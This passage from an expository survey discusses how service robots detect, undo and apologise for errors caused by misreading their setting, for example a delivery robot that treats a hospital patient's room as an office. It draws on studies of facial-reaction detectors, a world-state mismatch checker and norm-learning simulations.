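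How well a detector works also depends on whose face it is reading. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, filmed expressions from below the chin with a camera worn round the neck, and their model worked especially well on people in its training data. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports success in detecting repeated errors, but includes no test on entirely new people, such as the patients a robot on a ward meets every day.

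A robot can handle false alarms by asking the user whether something is wrong. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that watches the user's face and listens for remarks. If more than half of a four-second stretch looks like a reaction to an error, the arm pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user says yes, it becomes less sensitive for a while. In a study with 28 people, this system detected errors faster than one that waited for complaints, and people rated it more highly. But the arm ignores any reaction that comes more than three seconds after it last moved. This rule makes sense for a robot that drops things, but a delivery robot that used it could read out a private label while standing still and ignore the shocked reactions of everyone in the room.

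### Does a grimace mean "wrong setting"?

None of these detectors distinguishes a setting error from other faults. Giuliani and colleagues separate technical failures from social norm violations, in which the robot departs from the expected social script. A setting error usually leads to a norm violation, but a robot can also violate a norm because it never learned it, or do so on purpose. Janssens and colleagues also report that an earlier detector, based on head and shoulder movements, detected norm violations less well than technical failures.

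In the 2025 challenge, a setting error might not count as a departure from the design, since the delivery robot did exactly what its designers intended for an office. It would more likely count as a mismatch with the user's expectations, which was harder for the organisers' program to detect. Missed duties are even harder to detect, because there may be nobody awake to react when, for example, the robot fails to report that a patient is climbing out of bed.

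A robot can learn more from what people say than from how they look. When the coffee robot made an error in front of a group, someone volunteered information about it in 96% of cases, compared with 15% for people on their own. A nurse who tells a patient "it thinks this is an office" has identified the fault exactly. But the robot would have to listen to bedside conversations to learn this, which the norms of the ward may forbid.

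A facial alarm could still serve as one weak cue. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector raises an alarm in 40% of cases when the robot has misread its setting and in 10% when it hasn't. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a misreading by four, but a robot that was 99% sure it was in an office is still 96% sure. If there is no alarm, its confidence rises to 99.3%, so a patient who is too polite to react would make the robot slightly more confident in its mistake.

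### A system that checks for a "Do Not Disturb" sign

Another approach looks for trouble before the robot acts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, describe a system that compares what an instruction takes for granted with what the robot can verify. They call a conflict between the two a world-state mismatch. It exists when some condition meets both parts of this test:

the user assumes that it holds, and the robot's record of the world does not support it

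In one test case, someone tells the robot to enter a room and talk to the people inside, but a "Do Not Disturb" sign hangs on the door. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, lists what the instruction assumes, such as that the people inside are willing to talk, and what evidence would show whether those assumptions hold. The system then collects that evidence from the robot's own sensors, connected devices and records such as a calendar. A second call to the model drops every suspected conflict that the evidence doesn't support. Finally, the system chooses a response, prioritizing safety, then norms, then agreement between users, then efficiency. In this case, the robot should ask permission or stay outside.

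Zhang and colleagues ran ten cases five times each, moving objects slightly or resetting devices between runs. The system gave the expected response in 44 of the 50 runs, including all five with the sign. It did worst when people disagreed, for example when a doctor wanted to continue a treatment and the patient wanted to stop (three out of five). Three annotators labelled the runs without seeing the system's output. The full system chose the same type of mismatch as they did in 88% of runs, compared with 46% for a language model that collected no evidence.

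In a separate test that used only written prompts, the model identified the privacy problem in all 10 trials when the prompt included the states of the door sign, the lock and the calendar, and in none when the researchers removed them. This shows that the model used the evidence, but hardly anything else in the prompt could have revealed that the people inside wanted to be left alone.

The system is designed to catch a user's mistake, but in a setting error the robot is mistaken. If the robot has recorded the room as an office, that record supports reading out the label, and the test finds no mismatch. Worse, when a nurse says "don't wake him", the system might treat her assumption that someone is asleep as the error. A designer could instead use such conflicts as evidence that the robot has misread the room. The outside records would also help. A hospital's list of occupied beds doesn't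 depend on the robot's camera, so it can provide an independent second cue, unlike another picture of the same bed rail.

### Two learners walk from a library into a boardroom

If a robot is learning norms when it misreads a setting, an undetected error can still affect it after it leaves. Sarathy and colleagues simulated two learners that move from a library into a boardroom and observe what people endorse as permissible in each. These observations were yes-or-no answers from the people who had judged pictures of the two places. The first learner always identifies the room correctly. The second is uncertain only at the threshold, so it counts what it observes there towards the norms of both rooms.

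For every norm, each learner keeps an uncertainty interval and updates both ends of it after each observation:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value suggested by the observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. A larger p₂ makes the learner quicker to adapt and easier to mislead, the same trade-off that s controls for settings. These were some of the results:

| Is it allowed? | Share of people who said yes | Reliable learner | Unsure learner |
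|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

The unsure learner's interval for talking in the library is narrower than the reliable learner's (0.21 wide, compared with 0.37), but it does not contain the human value of 0.42. Across the ten norms with a human value, the reliable learner's interval always contains that value, while the unsure learner's does not contain it for six of them.

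The false confidence comes from counting the threshold observations twice, once for each room. This gives the unsure learner more observations per room, which narrows its intervals. But the extra observations for the library partly reflect the boardroom, where everyone accepts talking. Suppose 25 out of 60 people in a library endorse talking, or 42%. If the learner adds 40 endorsements that belong to the boardroom, it has 65 out of 100. Its estimate rises from 42% to 65%, and the larger sample makes the interval narrower.

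Double counting also hides a lack of data. Neither learner had data on drinking in the library. The reliable one kept the interval [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance, while the unsure one narrowed its interval based on what it had observed on the way into the boardroom.

A learner could discard observations made at the threshold between two rooms, or hold them back until it can identify which room they belong to. It could also divide each observation between the rooms, in shares that add up to one. That would still mix the two sets of norms, but it wouldn't count any observation more than once.

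Sarathy and colleagues show single simulated runs, so we can't tell how much the intervals would vary across repeated runs. Still, the error is in the direction we would expect from the method, and it matters for correcting the robot. A delivery robot that has learned office norms under the label "patient's room" will behave badly even after someone tells it where it is.

### What the robot should undo and whom it should tell

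When the delivery robot discovers that it is in a patient's room, it should first stop whatever the norms there forbid, even in the middle of a word. It can then review its log of everything it has done since it last had good reason to be sure of its setting, where it will find the greeting and the label. It should also check for duties it missed, because some may still be urgent. If the robot ignored a patient climbing out of bed two minutes ago, calling a nurse matters more than apologising for the noise.

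The robot can reverse some mistakes by returning a box, ending its wait for a signature or removing what it learned under the wrong label, but it can't make the neighbour forget what he heard. Filming in a bathroom is only partly reversible. The robot can delete the recording, but that may also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A hospital could have the robot delete the pictures and keep the time, the setting probabilities and the action it chose. If a copy has already gone to a server or a nurse's phone, the robot has to report that too.

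A robot's apology can repeat the harm if it restates the private information, as in "I'm sorry I told everyone about your incontinence pads." The robot should say briefly that it has made a mistake and leave the details to a member of staff who can speak to the patient in private. Staff need to know even if the patient noticed nothing, because a patient who was asleep during the disclosure can't report it.

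Zhang and colleagues summarise several experiments on robot apologies. Apologies in which the robot accepts the blame can restore more trust than denials, and denying the mistake may be worse than saying nothing. Apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. This matters more for the nurses, who will hear the delivery robot apologise every time, than for a patient who may hear it once. A broken promise also damages trust more than a failure after a simpler attempt to repair trust, so the robot should avoid saying "it won't happen again" unless someone has fixed the cause.

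In the recipe study by Janssens and colleagues, the robot also apologised, explained itself or made promises, and participants often found this unnatural, especially when it disrupted the conversation. Being liked also doesn't prove that a robot has made amends. The workshop report describes a study in which people liked a robot with deliberate faults better than one that worked perfectly, but they might have felt differently if the fault had exposed their medical details.

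### Who is to blame for "I took this for an office"?

People learn from this kind of explanation that the robot didn't mean to embarrass anyone. An honest mistake about the facts usually lessens a person's blame if they couldn't easily have known better. A porter who walks into an unmarked room deserves more sympathy than one who ignores a bed, a cuff and a nurse. By the same standard, the robot's excuse is weak if its camera recorded all three.

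It is uncertain whether people extend the same allowance to robots. They might forgive a robot that breaks a norm because it misread the setting, as they would a confused visitor, or they might think that a machine with a map has no excuse. The dilemma experiments by Malle and colleagues don't settle this, because people in them judged a robot that understood its situation and had to choose between two harms. The apology experiments don't settle it either, because people may trust a robot again without blaming it less.

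The explanation may also help show who shares responsibility for the mistake, depending on why the robot took the room for an office. If "patient's room" wasn't on its list of settings, the designers left it out. If the classifier was trained only on offices, whoever approved it for a ward should have tested it there. If the robot raised an alarm and a remote operator told it to carry on, the operator shares the blame. If a nurse answered its question wrongly while she was busy with a syringe, whoever made the robot ask her is partly at fault.

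A robot that accepts the blame may gain trust but weaken accountability. An apology like "That was my mistake" works in the experiments, but it presents the robot as responsible, and the robot can't retrain its own classifier or pay compensation. "My software was never tested in patients' rooms" would be more useful to the hospital, although a patient could hear it as an excuse. The robot can give the patient the short apology and send the fuller account to people who can change its software or take it off the ward.
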